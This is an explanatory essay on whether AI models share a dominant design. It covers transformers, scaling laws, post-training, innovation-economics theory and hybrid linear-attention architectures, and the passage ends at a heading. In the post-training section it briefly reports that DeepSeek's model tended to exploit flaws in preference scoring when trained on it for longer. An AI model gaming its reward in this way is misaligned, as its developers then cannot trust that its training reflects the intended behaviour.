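# Whether the AI industry has converged on a dominant design, and what that would mean for research risk

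## How today's leading AI models are built

The best-known AI systems of 2026, such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT models, Google's Gemini and Moonshot AI's Kimi, are large language models, which are programs that read text, and often images, and reply in text, one small piece at a time. The companies that make them compete with one another, in the United States and China, but appear to use much the same method. Some observers conclude that AI already has a dominant design, a product architecture that most makers in an industry adopt. Others expect the shared method to stop improving before it reaches human-level intelligence, which would put a great deal of money at risk because so much is invested in one idea.

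### Networks, weights and attention

A neural network is a large mathematical function that turns numbers into other numbers through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, or parameters, adds up the results, and applies another simple operation to the sum before passing it on. The weights determine how strongly one unit affects the next, and they store what the network has learned. They start out random, and a procedure called gradient descent, rather than a programmer, adjusts them. It repeatedly runs the network on examples, measures the error, calculates which direction to change each weight to reduce that error, and changes each one slightly in that direction. Deep learning means doing this with networks of many layers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, describes deep learning as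 the basis of general-purpose AI models.

The networks are now very large. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 with 671 billion weights, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 of July 2026 has 2.8 trillion, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). Both are "mixture-of-experts" networks, which split some layers into many parallel sub-networks, or experts, and send each piece of text through only a few, so neither model uses all its weights at once. Raschka reports in *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison* that DeepSeek V3, the model underneath R1, has 256 experts in each such layer and activates nine at a time, so it uses about 37 billion weights at any step.

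A network's architecture is the way its units connect, and the one that matters here is the transformer. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for machine translation. The leading language networks before it were recurrent. They read a sentence one word at a time and carried a running summary along, so each step could begin only after the previous one had finished. The transformer drops the running summary and relates all the positions in a text to one another directly, through an operation called attention.

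Attention works as follows. The model cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers, a vector. From each vector the layer computes three more: a query, a key and a value. It compares one token's query with the keys of the other tokens by multiplying matching entries and adding them up, which gives a score for each pair. It divides the scores by the square root of the key's length, *d*, to keep them from growing too large, and a function called softmax then converts them into positive shares that add up to one. The token's new vector is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its share. For all tokens together:

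Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

In "she walked along the river to the bank", attention can add a large share of information from "river" to the vector for "bank", so that it represents the side of a stream rather than a place that lends money. In a model that generates text, a mask blocks information from later tokens, so each position uses only itself and earlier tokens. Each layer of the original transformer ran eight of these attention operations in parallel, then applied a small ordinary neural network to every position. The model had six such layers in each of its two halves. DeepSeek V3 has 61 layers that use its own version of this design.

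Training can run in parallel on graphics chips because no position has to wait for the one before it. Vaswani and colleagues trained their larger model in three and a half days on eight of these chips, and it beat the best earlier English-to-German translation systems with a fraction of the training computation. But attention compares every token with every other, so the work grows with the square of the text's length. Some recent "hybrid" models, including Kimi K3, therefore replace most of their attention layers with a kind that needs less computation. *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* explains that these replacement layers keep a memory of fixed size.

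### Pre-training and the scaling law

A transformer starts with random weights, so its output is nonsense at first. The first and longest stage of its training, pre-training, consists of predicting text. Given a passage, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. Gradient descent then adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next more probable. The loss, or error, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, averaged over the text. If the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.5, the loss on that token is 0.69; at 0.1, it is 2.30.

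The text supplies its own answers, so nobody has to label it and developers can use enormous quantities. The Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025) reports that Moonshot pre-trained an earlier model on 15.5 trillion tokens, and *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports 17.5 trillion for the main stage of its model's pre-training. At three quarters of a word per token, a person reading 250 words a minute without sleep would need nearly 90,000 years to read the smaller amount. Predicting the next line of a proof or a program well takes more than a feel for common phrases. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the news outlet Transformer, grants that models have had to build complex representations of language to predict it as well as they now do.

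How much better does a model get with more computing power? Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers ranging from 768 weights to 1.5 billion and found that the loss fell along a smooth curve. Provided that the model's size and the amount of data grow along with the computing power *C*, the curve is a power law:

L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.05

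Here C₀ is a constant that depends on details such as how the model divides text into tokens. Suppose a model has a loss of 3.0. Ten times the computing power would multiply the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, bringing it to 2.67, an improvement of 11 per cent. A hundred times would bring it to 2.38. Halving the original loss to 1.5 would take about a million times the computing power. These returns are poor but predictable, and a company can justify the cost of a training run much more easily if it can forecast the result.

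Kaplan and colleagues also found that the transformer's exact shape hardly mattered. With the number of weights held fixed, varying the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 changed the loss only slightly. This gave researchers a reason to work on size before proportions, but the experiments compared only variants of the transformer and didn't show how a quite different architecture would perform.

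The formula cannot hold forever, because it lets the loss fall towards zero and no model can predict every next word. Kaplan and colleagues expected the curve to flatten at some point, and later researchers, as *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models* (2024) recounts, added a constant for the part of the loss that no model can remove: L(C) = L∞ + A·C^−α. The slope α differs between experimental settings, so *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the law as a local empirical model, not a universal one. The law has held up reasonably well within those limits. *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) again found approximate power laws for ordinary next-token models over the budgets it covered. But the law forecasts only a model's error in predicting text, not which tasks the model will be able to do at that level of error.

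### Training after pre-training

A pre-trained model continues text. Given a question, it may well continue with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. Developers turn it into an assistant through post-training, much of which is reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, something scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely.

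People supplied the scores at first. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI had people compare pairs of outputs, then used their preferences as the reward for further training of GPT-3. The resulting model, InstructGPT, had the same architecture as GPT-3 but followed explicit instructions more reliably. Developers still use human preferences. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports pre-training on web text, other datasets and text from other models, then substantial post-training, and mentions paid workers who choose between answers. Its account of the training process does not specify the architecture. Because companies keep such details secret, statements about how the closed models work need the words "as far as outsiders know".

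Human scoring is slow, and people are easily fooled by a proof that merely looks right. For some tasks a program can do the checking: a mathematics problem with a known answer, or code that must pass a set of tests. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The best-documented early case is DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The company took its pre-trained V3 model and had it write 16 answers to each question. A simple rule gave credit for a correct final answer and for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required places. The procedure then compared each answer's reward *r* with the rest of its group:

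advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose four of the 16 answers are right and score 1, while the others score 0. Each right answer then has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, and training adjusts the weights to make the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 answers are right, or all are wrong, the scores are identical and the model learns nothing from them. The method therefore needs questions that the model can already answer some of the time, which is one reason it starts from a well pre-trained network.

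Accuracy on the 2024 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent during training. The only thing the rule scored about the reasoning was where it appeared, yet the reasoning grew steadily longer, and the model increasingly rechecked its own steps and tried other approaches. Researchers already knew that a prompt such as "Let's think step by step" improves answers. Writing out the steps should help because the network does a limited amount of computation for each token, so more tokens mean more computation, and later tokens can attend to intermediate results already written. A developer can therefore improve answers by using more computing power when the model is answering, as well as during training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* credits this technique with particularly large gains in mathematics, software engineering and science.

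The first DeepSeek model trained with checkable rewards alone mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning and was hard to read, so the company added rounds of training on example answers and a second stage of reinforcement learning that included preference scores. It used those scores only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because the model tended to exploit flaws in the scoring when they were used for longer.

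Most current pipelines have a similar outline, with many more parts. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) lists pre-training, a "mid-training" stage, an extension to longer texts, training on example answers, training on preferences and finally reinforcement learning. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a departure from the usual practice. Its developers trained a separate copy of the model for each domain and merged the weights, because they worried that progress in one domain would come at the expense of others. The later stages now matter a great deal. IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* reports that Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro by running reinforcement learning on K3 across hundreds of domains, and that the model's net improvement over the average on Agent Arena, a ranking that draws on real users' sessions, rose from 0.9 to 5.1 per cent. Moonshot also changed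 some attention layers, so the extra training may not explain the whole gain.

### Frozen weights and learning in context

When post-training ends, the developer freezes the weights and releases the model. After that, the model does not learn from use in the ordinary sense. Even if a million people correct the same mistake, the weights stay the same until the developer trains a new version.

The exception is in-context learning. If a user puts a few examples of a new task into the input, such as five words of an invented language with their translations, the model will often continue the pattern correctly, because attention lets each new token draw on the examples. The weights do not change, so the learning lasts only while the examples stay inside the context window, the text the model can take into account at once. Kimi K3's window holds a million tokens, enough for several long books,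 but each new conversation starts with an empty window.

### From the perceptron to reasoning models

The oldest part of today's design is the neural network, which dates from the late 1950s, when the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt designed the perceptron, a simple network that adjusted the strength of its connections with experience. By 1971, according to Transformer, most of the field had turned to rules written by hand. Researchers in that decade questioned doctors about bacterial infections and coded the answers as hundreds of if-then statements. Networks came back decisively in 2012 with AlexNet, an image-recognition system on which Ilya Sutskever, later a co-founder of OpenAI, had worked. The transformer followed in 2017 and the scaling law in 2020. OpenAI released ChatGPT, a model trained on human feedback, in November 2022. It announced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024,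 four months before DeepSeek's R1 according to Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models*. By mid-2026, according to *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026), developers were judging their flagship models mainly on long tasks that the models carry out as agents.

The usual justification for relying so heavily on computing power comes from *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019). Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, found a recurring pattern in 70 years of AI research. Researchers built their own understanding of a problem into a program, which helped for a while, but then progress stalled and a more general method that could use much more computation overtook it. In 1997, a program that relied on massive search beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of chess. The same thing happened in Go 20 years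 later, and had begun to happen in speech recognition in the 1970s. Sutton argued that because computation keeps getting cheaper, researchers should prefer search and learning, the methods that can make use of any amount of it.

People often cite Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" in support of scaling language models, but it mentions neither language models nor the transformer. Sutton wanted systems that make their own discoveries rather than contain what people have already discovered. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks fits that goal fairly well. Pre-training on human writing fits it less well, so a reader could accept Sutton's whole argument and still doubt the current way of building models.

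In this history, "the paradigm" could mean any of four things, each contained in the one before. The broadest is deep learning, which has led the field since 2012. The second is the transformer, and the third is the practice of training larger transformers on more text. The narrowest is the present recipe, in which developers pre-train a large transformer-based network to predict text and other data, then train it further with feedback and reinforcement learning. The version of this recipe that includes long written reasoning has been public for little more than two years. A laboratory could abandon a narrower paradigm and keep a broader one, for example by replacing the transformer but still using deep learning.

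## What counts as a dominant design or a paradigm

People use both "dominant design" and "paradigm" for any of these four levels, often interchangeably. A dominant design is a product design that most makers adopt, after which they compete on refinement and cost. A paradigm is the set of methods, problems and standards of success that guides a research community. If every AI company sold transformers while half of all AI researchers expected something else to replace them, the industry would have a dominant design, but the field would have no settled paradigm at the level of the transformer.

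### From many designs to one

William Abernathy of Harvard and James Utterback of MIT developed the idea of a dominant design in the 1970s, largely from the history of the car industry. Utterback's *Innovation and Industrial Evolution in Manufacturing Industries* divides an industry's development into three phases. In the "fluid" phase, a few firms sell crude, expensive products that differ widely. They don't yet know what customers will want or which technical approach will provide it, and both kinds of uncertainty lower the expected value of research. The firms rely on general-purpose equipment and skilled workers because their products change so often.

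The "transitional" phase begins as customers find out what the product is good for. At least one design becomes stable enough to sell in volume, and firms put more effort into changing how they make it. Utterback expects larger research budgets at this point, because a firm that knows what its customers want can take more technical risk. A dominant design marks the start of the "specific" phase, in which a few large firms sell nearly identical products at low margins. By then they have bought machines that can make only this product, so even a small change in the design may require expensive changes in the factory.

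Abernathy and Utterback originally expected a dominant design to emerge once in the life of a product. In 1990, the management scholars Anderson and Tushman proposed a repeating cycle, after studying cement from 1888, glass from 1893 and minicomputers from 1958, each up to the early 1980s. A breakthrough, or "discontinuity", starts an era of ferment in which many versions of the new technology compete. That era ends when a single dominant design emerges, and small improvements follow until the next breakthrough. They found that where patents did not matter much, a single dominant design generally followed each breakthrough. The breakthrough itself never became the dominant design, and the design that won lagged behind the best performance available at the time.

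Anderson and Tushman found that most of the technical progress in the three industries they studied came during eras of ferment, before a dominant design emerged. Abernathy and Utterback, in a 1978 article excerpted in Technology Review's *The Evolution of Innovation* (2010), credited minor improvements with more than half of the eventual economic gain from products such as light bulbs, paper and steel. Both findings can be right, since a technical leap may be worth little until years of small changes have made it cheap. So convergence on one design is weak evidence about how much more value an industry will produce.

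### Designs within designs

Murmann and Frenken (2006), in *Toward a systematic framework for research on dominant designs*, reviewed the empirical studies and found that researchers had used the term "dominant design" for whole products, for parts, and at different degrees of detail. They propose treating a product as a nested system, in which each level can go through its own cycle of breakthrough, ferment and settlement. For example, carmakers might agree on the design of the car, the engine or the cylinders without agreeing on the other two.

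They then need a rule for deciding which parts matter, because no two makers' products match in every part. They borrow the term "pleiotropy" from biology, where it means the number of traits a gene affects, and use it for the number of a product's functions that change when a designer changes a component. The type of engine affects a car's speed, range, noise and refuelling, whereas the shape of the headlamps affects far fewer functions. Suppose that a change has an even chance of helping or harming each function it affects, independently of the others. A change that affects one function then has a one-in-two chance of doing no harm, but a change that affects five has only a one-in-32 chance. Designers therefore tend not to change the high-pleiotropy parts, which make up the core, once they work.

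In Murmann and Frenken's definition, a dominant design exists when most designs in a class use the same technology for their core components. The core can include an interface, such as the rules by which parts of a computer connect. Murmann and Frenken treat dominance as a matter of degree and ask researchers to state the level of detail, the period and the measure they used.

Settling the core also makes engineering much easier. Early glider builders varied nine features, including the number, arrangement and shape of the wings, and the variants they tried allow 12,960,000 combinations. If everyone makes the same choices for the first four features, 6,000 combinations remain. Nobody then explores the other 2,159 ways of setting those four features, one of which might be better.

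Christensen, Suarez and Utterback (1996), in *Strategies for Survival in Fast-Changing Industries*, tracked hard disk makers from 1975 to 1990. They identified four features of the dominant design, two architectural and two components. The architectural features reduced a firm's risk of failure, while the components had no significant effect. New component technologies, some of them radical, kept arriving long after the architecture had settled. This finding amends Abernathy and Utterback's model, in which attention moves from the product to the process.

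### Concentration and popularity

Whether an industry has a dominant design depends on how sales are split among designs, so it can have one without market concentration, in which a few companies make most of the sales. More than 50 firms were making hard disks in 1983, when most of the dominant design was in place, and about half as many remained in 1989. JVC licensed its VHS video recorder format to many other manufacturers. After IBM's System/360 set the pattern for mainframe computers in the 1960s, fewer companies entered the market for whole computers, but Murmann and Frenken report that the number of publicly traded companies making subsystems rose from 95 in 1970 to 244 in 1980. An industry could also be concentrated without having a dominant design, if one firm sold most of the products but offered several incompatible designs.

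A popular design may also disappear without influencing other designs. In 1982, 42 per cent of new hard disk models used a stepper motor, which moved the reading head in fixed steps. These motors were cheap, but disks expand and contract with temperature, and the fixed steps could not follow tightly packed tracks as they shifted. By 1987 the vast majority of new models used an older kind, the voice coil motor.

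Some writers use the term more broadly. In *The Emergence of Dominant Designs in Artificial Intelligence*, Ferràs-Hernández, Nylund and Brem (2023) expected a dominant design for AI to rest on business models as much as on technology, with companies selling AI as a service. Companies can sell access to a model over the internet with almost any architecture, so we could infer little about research risk from agreement on that business model.

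### Kuhn's paradigms and Dosi's trajectories

The historian of science Thomas Kuhn made the term "paradigm" famous in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). In one of his main uses of the word, a paradigm is a scientific achievement, such as Newton's mechanics, that a community takes as its model for further work. The achievement gives researchers puzzles to solve and a standard for judging solutions. Kuhn called this puzzle-solving "normal science". When scientists can't solve a puzzle, they first suspect a mistake or a missing detail. They reconsider the paradigm only when serious failures accumulate and an alternative is available.

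They have good reason to be patient. In the nineteenth century, Uranus strayed from the orbit Newton's theory predicted. Astronomers kept the theory, supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, and found Neptune in 1846. Mercury strayed too, and some astronomers again proposed an unknown planet, but there was none, and Einstein replaced Newton's theory of gravity in 1915. The two anomalies looked much alike before they were explained. Anyone deciding whether a failure of today's AI models calls for more scaling or a different method has a similar problem.

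Murmann and Frenken compare a product's core components to the core assumptions of a research programme, as the philosopher Imre Lakatos described them. Researchers protect those assumptions by adjusting secondary ones, much as engineers keep the core and change the periphery. The comparison is useful, but while sales figures can establish a dominant design, establishing a paradigm requires looking at which problems researchers think are worth solving and what they accept as a solution. Thousands of independent laboratories may share a paradigm, so research need not be concentrated in a few of them. Wide use of a tool is not enough to establish a paradigm, because researchers may use the tool for convenience while disagreeing on both points.

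The economist Giovanni Dosi carried Kuhn's idea over to engineering. His *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories* (1982) defines a technological paradigm as a pattern for solving selected technical problems with selected scientific principles and materials, and a trajectory as the direction of ordinary progress within it. Dosi thought that technical and economic factors shaped that direction together, and that neither customer demand nor scientific discovery explained it alone. Each paradigm also has its own idea of progress, as Funk notes in *Technological Change within Hierarchies*, which applies Dosi's work to computers. Hard disk engineers, for example, raised the number of data tracks per inch tenfold, from 450 in 1983 to 4,500 in 1994, but that measure doesn't apply to memory chips, which have no tracks. Researchers can likewise make fast progress by their field's own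 measures while leaving a rival approach unmeasured.

### Lock-in

The economist Brian Arthur asked what happens when a technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it. Railway gauge is a standard case, cited in *Path Dependence*, an economic-history encyclopedia entry: a railway gains from using the same width of track as the lines it connects to. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, analysed such choices with a simple model. Two technologies, A and B, compete for buyers who arrive one at a time in random order. Half of the buyers naturally prefer A and half prefer B, but everyone also gains from earlier adoption:

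value of a technology = buyer's own valuation + r × number of earlier adopters

Suppose A-lovers value A at 10 and B at 8, B-lovers have the opposite values, and *r* is 0.1. At first everyone buys the one they prefer. But if a chance early run of B-lovers puts B more than 20 buyers ahead, its extra 0.1 per adopter outweighs the A-lovers' preference for A, and they choose B too. Every later buyer then chooses B, and its lead keeps growing.

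Arthur drew four conclusions about markets of this kind. Nobody can predict the winner from supply and demand alone. Small events need not average out. Even if each buyer chooses sensibly, the result can be worse for everyone than the alternative, for instance if B wins but A would have improved faster with use. Modest policies may fail to reverse the outcome. For example, once B is 200 buyers ahead, a subsidy of 1 for A changes nobody's choice.

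A dominant design is therefore locked in only if leaving it would be costly even when a better technology exists. Murmann and Frenken list several other reasons a design may win. It may be the best technical compromise, its owner may have made clever alliances, or the interested parties may have negotiated a standard. A design that won on merit, with little investment tied to it, could lose its position quickly when something better appears. Two designs with the same market share could therefore differ greatly in how easily they can be replaced.

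### Keyboards, petrol cars and the DC-3

Economists have argued over the QWERTY keyboard for decades. IIASA, the research institute in Austria where Arthur wrote the 1983 paper, presents the layout as dominant but not the most efficient. "The Fable of the Keys" (1990), by the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, counters that the case for QWERTY's best-known rival, the Dvorak layout, rested on poor tests, some of them linked to its inventor, August Dvorak. It cites a 1956 trial for the US government, which found that retraining typists on Dvorak was not worth the cost.

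QWERTY is a dominant design because nearly all keyboards for English use it. The dispute is about whether its users are trapped. If Dvorak is barely faster, people stay with QWERTY because they have little to gain by switching, so their staying isn't evidence of a harmful mistake. Showing that lock-in does harm requires good evidence about the alternative, which is hard to get when hardly anyone invests in it.

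The petrol car is a more settled case. Early makers disagreed about whether to use steam, electric or petrol engines, whether to steer with a wheel or a tiller, and whether to build in wood or metal. Abernathy dated the victory of the petrol engine to 1902 and identified the V-8, a particular arrangement of cylinders, as the dominant design of the 1930s. These dates describe different levels of the same product. Once the core design was settled, engineers worked on pistons, fuel inlets, lamps and seats. Kim Clark, a management scholar quoted by Murmann and Frenken, observed that engineers would have had a different agenda if electric cars had won, with battery chemistry near the top. The car industry left much of that work undone for decades. Makers of portable electronics later paid for better batteries, which helped to bring the electric car back. This fits Utterback's warning that major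 product changes often come from outside an industry.

The Douglas DC-3 airliner was a dominant design that was later displaced, but only in part. According to Abernathy and Utterback's article, commercial aircraft saw no major innovation between the DC-3's introduction in 1936 and the arrival of jets in the 1950s. Manufacturers refined the design, and the operating cost of carrying a passenger one mile fell by a further 50 per cent. Jets then replaced the propeller and piston engine, but they kept fixed wings for lift and a separate engine for thrust, a principle that dates from 1809. The outcome of a 1940 bet on "the present design of aircraft" would therefore have depended on whether it meant the type of engine or this underlying principle. Researchers also disagree about when the design was dominant. A study in Murmann and Frenken's review, which measured how often features appeared across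 aircraft models, found dominance only from 1933 to 1942, after which planes became more varied as they served more purposes.

### Recognising a dominant design in time

All of these verdicts were made in hindsight. Anderson and Tushman held that a dominant design can be known only in retrospect, which would make the concept nearly useless to anyone deciding what research to fund now. Office computer networks show the risk of judging early. History of Computer Communications' *Appendix A* gives IBM's token ring, which came out in 1986 and quickly gained market share, as an example of a dominant design. A later study in Murmann and Frenken's review instead names Ethernet, which outlasted token ring, and dates its dominance to the mid-1980s.

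One reply is to set a threshold. Anderson and Tushman required a single configuration, or a narrow range of them, to account for more than 50 per cent of new sales or installations for at least four years. This prevents people from declaring a dominant design whenever they like, but it requires a four-year wait, and the answer still depends on how narrowly one defines a configuration.

Christensen and colleagues instead recorded which innovations later products retained. The share of new hard disk models with the Winchester architecture, which sealed the disks and heads in a dust-free case, rose from 1 per cent in 1975 to 12 per cent in 1980 and 88 per cent in 1985. Four different firms contributed the four features of the dominant design, and a fifth, Maxtor, first combined them in 1983. An observer could have followed these shares year by year, without waiting for a dominant design to emerge.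 But the researchers chose the four features in the 1990s, after they knew which features had survived. Somebody tracking features in 1982 might well have included the stepper motor, which was not one of the four.

Utterback also reports four early signs of a future dominant design, which George White proposed in 1978. Such a design tends to remove a basic technical constraint without imposing a strict new one, make innovations in other parts more valuable, open new markets, and build on existing operations. The transformer fits the first sign only partly, since it let training run in parallel but made long texts require much more computation. These signs can guide an early judgement, but a hopeful observer could find them in many designs that later failed.

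### Five tests for AI

These methods all require judgement, but together they suggest what to measure. Each test below needs a separate answer for deep learning, for the transformer and for the present recipe, because the answers can differ by level, as they did for aircraft and cars. All five tests concern products, so evidence of a paradigm has to come from the problems researchers work on and the standards they apply.

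1. Share of new models. More than half of new models should have the same core, and should continue to do so for at least four years. Reasoning models have been public only since September 2024, so a recipe that includes long written reasoning could not pass before late 2028. A count of releases may also give a different result from a count weighted by use.

2. Stability of the core over generations. The core should survive in successive models from different makers while other parts change. This requires deciding in advance what the core is. If it is attention of any kind, a hybrid model keeps it, but if it is full attention in every layer, a hybrid model has already departed from it.

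3. A shift from product to process innovation. Developers should spend less effort on rival architectures and more on making the accepted one cheaper and better. New components do not count against this, as disk drives show. The test is awkward for AI because a new training method changes what the model can do, whereas a new welding machine can leave the car as it was.

4. Specialised complementary assets. Companies should own chips, software and skills that would lose value if the core changed. This is the main evidence for lock-in. Chips that run any large neural network well tie a company to deep learning, but only equipment or software tuned to attention ties it to the transformer.

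5. Exit or marginality of rival designs. Firms with other designs should fail, convert or retreat into niches. In hard disks, firms that adopted the key elements of the dominant design were more than twice as likely to survive as those that ignored it. A rival AI architecture with research funding and almost no customers would count as marginal here, although it could still replace the leader later.

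## Whether the leading models share one design

Applying these tests requires knowing how the models work inside, so most of the evidence comes from open-weight models, whose trained weights anyone can download. Raschka's *Attention Mechanism Distribution* sorts 101 of them by the kind of attention they use, from GPT-2 in 2019 to releases from 2026. Only one, a recurrent model called xLSTM 7B, has no attention layers. The list is one engineer's selection. It counts variants of the same model separately and doesn't account for how many people use each model.

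### Blocks that have changed little since 2019

Most of these models are "decoder-style" transformers. The original transformer had one half that processed a sentence and another that generated its translation, and a decoder-style model keeps only the second half. It consists of nearly identical blocks stacked in sequence, each with an attention layer followed by a feed-forward network, a small network that processes each position separately. Raschka finds GPT-2 and DeepSeek V3 structurally similar, although they were released more than five years apart. In between, developers changed how the model represents word order, replaced a function inside the feed-forward network and made attention more efficient.

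Two of the more efficient versions of attention still let every token attend to every earlier one. In grouped-query attention, which 65 of the 101 models use, several of the parallel attention operations, or heads, share keys and values. Multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced and 24 of the models use, compresses the keys and values into shorter vectors before storing them.

Mixture of experts changes the other half of the block, replacing its single feed-forward network with many parallel ones, called experts. A small network called the router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the few that score highest, eight of them in DeepSeek V3. That model also has a shared expert that processes every token, so the others do not each have to learn the most common patterns. The design saves computation but not storage, because the next token may need any of the experts.

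The large models compared in *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026), including Kimi K2.5, GLM-5 and Qwen3.5, all use experts, but their developers chose different numbers of them. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) describes a router that activates 16 of 896 experts. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick activates only two, each four times as wide as one of DeepSeek's. Small models often have no experts. Nanbeige 4.1, a 3-billion-weight model that can run on a laptop, has the same components as Meta's older Llama 3.2.

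Laboratories also copy one another openly. Moonshot's K2 is an enlarged DeepSeek V3, and Mistral, a French company, adopted the same architecture for Mistral Large 3. The Chinese company Z.ai took two of DeepSeek's attention methods for GLM-5. The details that differ often seem to matter little. The start-up Arcee AI changed several parts of the block in its Trinity Large model, but the pre-trained version performs almost identically to Z.ai's GLM-4.5, a model of similar size.

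### Why developers want to replace attention

Attention is the part of the block that developers now disagree about most, because it requires so much computation on long texts. The model compares each token's query with the key of every token before it, so a text of 1,000 tokens requires about half a million comparisons, one of 10,000 tokens about 50 million, and one of a million tokens about 500 billion.

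Memory is a problem too. To avoid recalculating everything for each new token, the model stores the keys and values of all earlier ones:

memory per layer = tokens × heads × head length × 2 × bytes per number

The factor of 2 is there because each token has both a key and a value. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) calculate that a single layer with 32 heads of length 128 needs 512 megabytes of memory for a text of 32,000 tokens. A model has dozens of layers, and a company may be serving thousands of users.

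A linear-attention layer does not keep this growing list. Each head has one table of numbers, *S*, and updates it with every token. In Gated DeltaNet, a common type, the update is

S_new = α S_old (I − β k kᵀ) + β v kᵀ

Here *k* and *v* are the current token's key and value, *I* is the identity matrix, and α and β are numbers between 0 and 1 that the layer calculates from the token. To read from the table, the layer multiplies it by a query. If α and β are both 1 and the key has length 1, the bracket erases whatever the table held under that key, and the last term writes the new value in its place. A query equal to *k* then returns exactly *v*. A smaller β mixes the old value with the new one, and a smaller α makes the whole table fade.

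The table stays the same size however long the text is. CodePointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* reports that each head's table in Kimi K3 is a 128-by-128 matrix, which holds 16,384 numbers. An ordinary attention head of that width stores 256 numbers per token, so the table takes up as much room as 64 tokens would in an ordinary head. Computation grows only in proportion to the text's length, because each token triggers one update of fixed size.

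Linear layers sacrifice exact recall. A 128-dimensional space can hold at most 128 keys at right angles to one another. After that, new keys overlap with old ones, so writing one value disturbs others. If a user asks for an invoice number from page 3 of a 500-page file, full attention still has the keys and values for that number, while a linear layer has only what remains of them after all the later updates.

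Some linear layers can also handle tasks that require updating a state step by step, such as tracking which cup hides a ball through a long series of swaps. Merrill and colleagues point out that transformers cannot reliably represent these tasks. The version of Gated DeltaNet in their own model can, but they note that the Qwen and Kimi models use a version without the change that makes this possible.

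Hybrid models combine the two kinds of layer. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next has 48 layers in a repeating pattern of three linear and one full, so only 12 use full attention, and the memory that grows with the text falls to about a quarter. If each full layer needed 100 megabytes for a document, 48 would need 4.8 gigabytes and 12 would need 1.2, plus a small fixed amount for the linear layers' tables. Doubling the document's length would still double the 1.2 gigabytes and quadruple the work in those 12 layers, so this kind of hybrid delays the problem without removing it. Some developers go further with a second pattern, described in *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026), in which the remaining attention layers cover only a sliding window of recent tokens, so memory stops growing.

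### What the hybrids have gained

Alibaba's hybrid design began as a side project, Qwen3-Next, which could handle 262,000 tokens without special adjustment, compared with 32,000 for the company's earlier 235-billion-weight model. In February 2026, Alibaba moved the design into its main line with Qwen3.5. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same three-to-one pattern for Qwen3.5.

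Moonshot also tried the idea first on a smaller model, Kimi Linear, which has 48 billion weights. Raschka reports in *Beyond Standard LLMs* that it cut the stored keys and values by 75 per cent and generated text up to six times as fast as a comparable model with full attention. Moonshot then built K3, about 60 times larger, on the same plan. Moonshot says K3 gains about 2.5 times as much improvement from each unit of computing power as K2 did, but that figure also reflects sparser experts, new connections between layers, and better data and training methods, so outsiders can't tell how much comes from linear attention. Ant Group's Ling 2.5, a hybrid with a trillion weights, processes text 3.5 times as fast as Kimi K2 at 32,000 tokens, although its benchmark scores are not the highest.

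The cleanest comparison comes from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that publishes its data and code. Merrill and colleagues replaced three quarters of the attention layers in Olmo 3, a 7-billion-weight transformer, with Gated DeltaNet layers. They trained this hybrid on up to 6 trillion tokens, using nearly the same data and settings as for the original. The hybrid reached the same loss with 35 per cent fewer tokens, and the same score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, with 49 per cent fewer. On RULER, which tests finding and combining information in long texts, the hybrid scored 76.9 and the original 70.9 at 64,000 tokens when both used the same method of extending their context. At 4,000 tokens the hybrid scored slightly lower than the original, 92.8 against 95.8.

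The replaced layers were already sliding-window layers, so the experiment does not show how a hybrid compares with full attention throughout. Some of the advantage also disappeared in post-training. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the model, writes in Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures* that the same recipe that had worked for Olmo 3 brought large gains in knowledge but large losses in extended reasoning. His best guess is that the example answers, written by stronger "teacher" models, did not suit a student model with a different architecture.

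The choice of linear layer matters as well. In the institute's scaling experiments, the Gated DeltaNet hybrid did best and the plain transformer came third of five. A hybrid with Mamba-2, an older type of recurrent layer, ranked below the transformer. Yet Nvidia uses Mamba-2 layers throughout its Nemotron 3 family, which ranges from 4 billion to 550 billion weights. This doesn't mean Nvidia chose badly, since a company may accept less efficient training to get a model that is cheaper to serve. But makers of hybrids have not yet agreed on which linear layer to use.

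### MiniMax's change of mind

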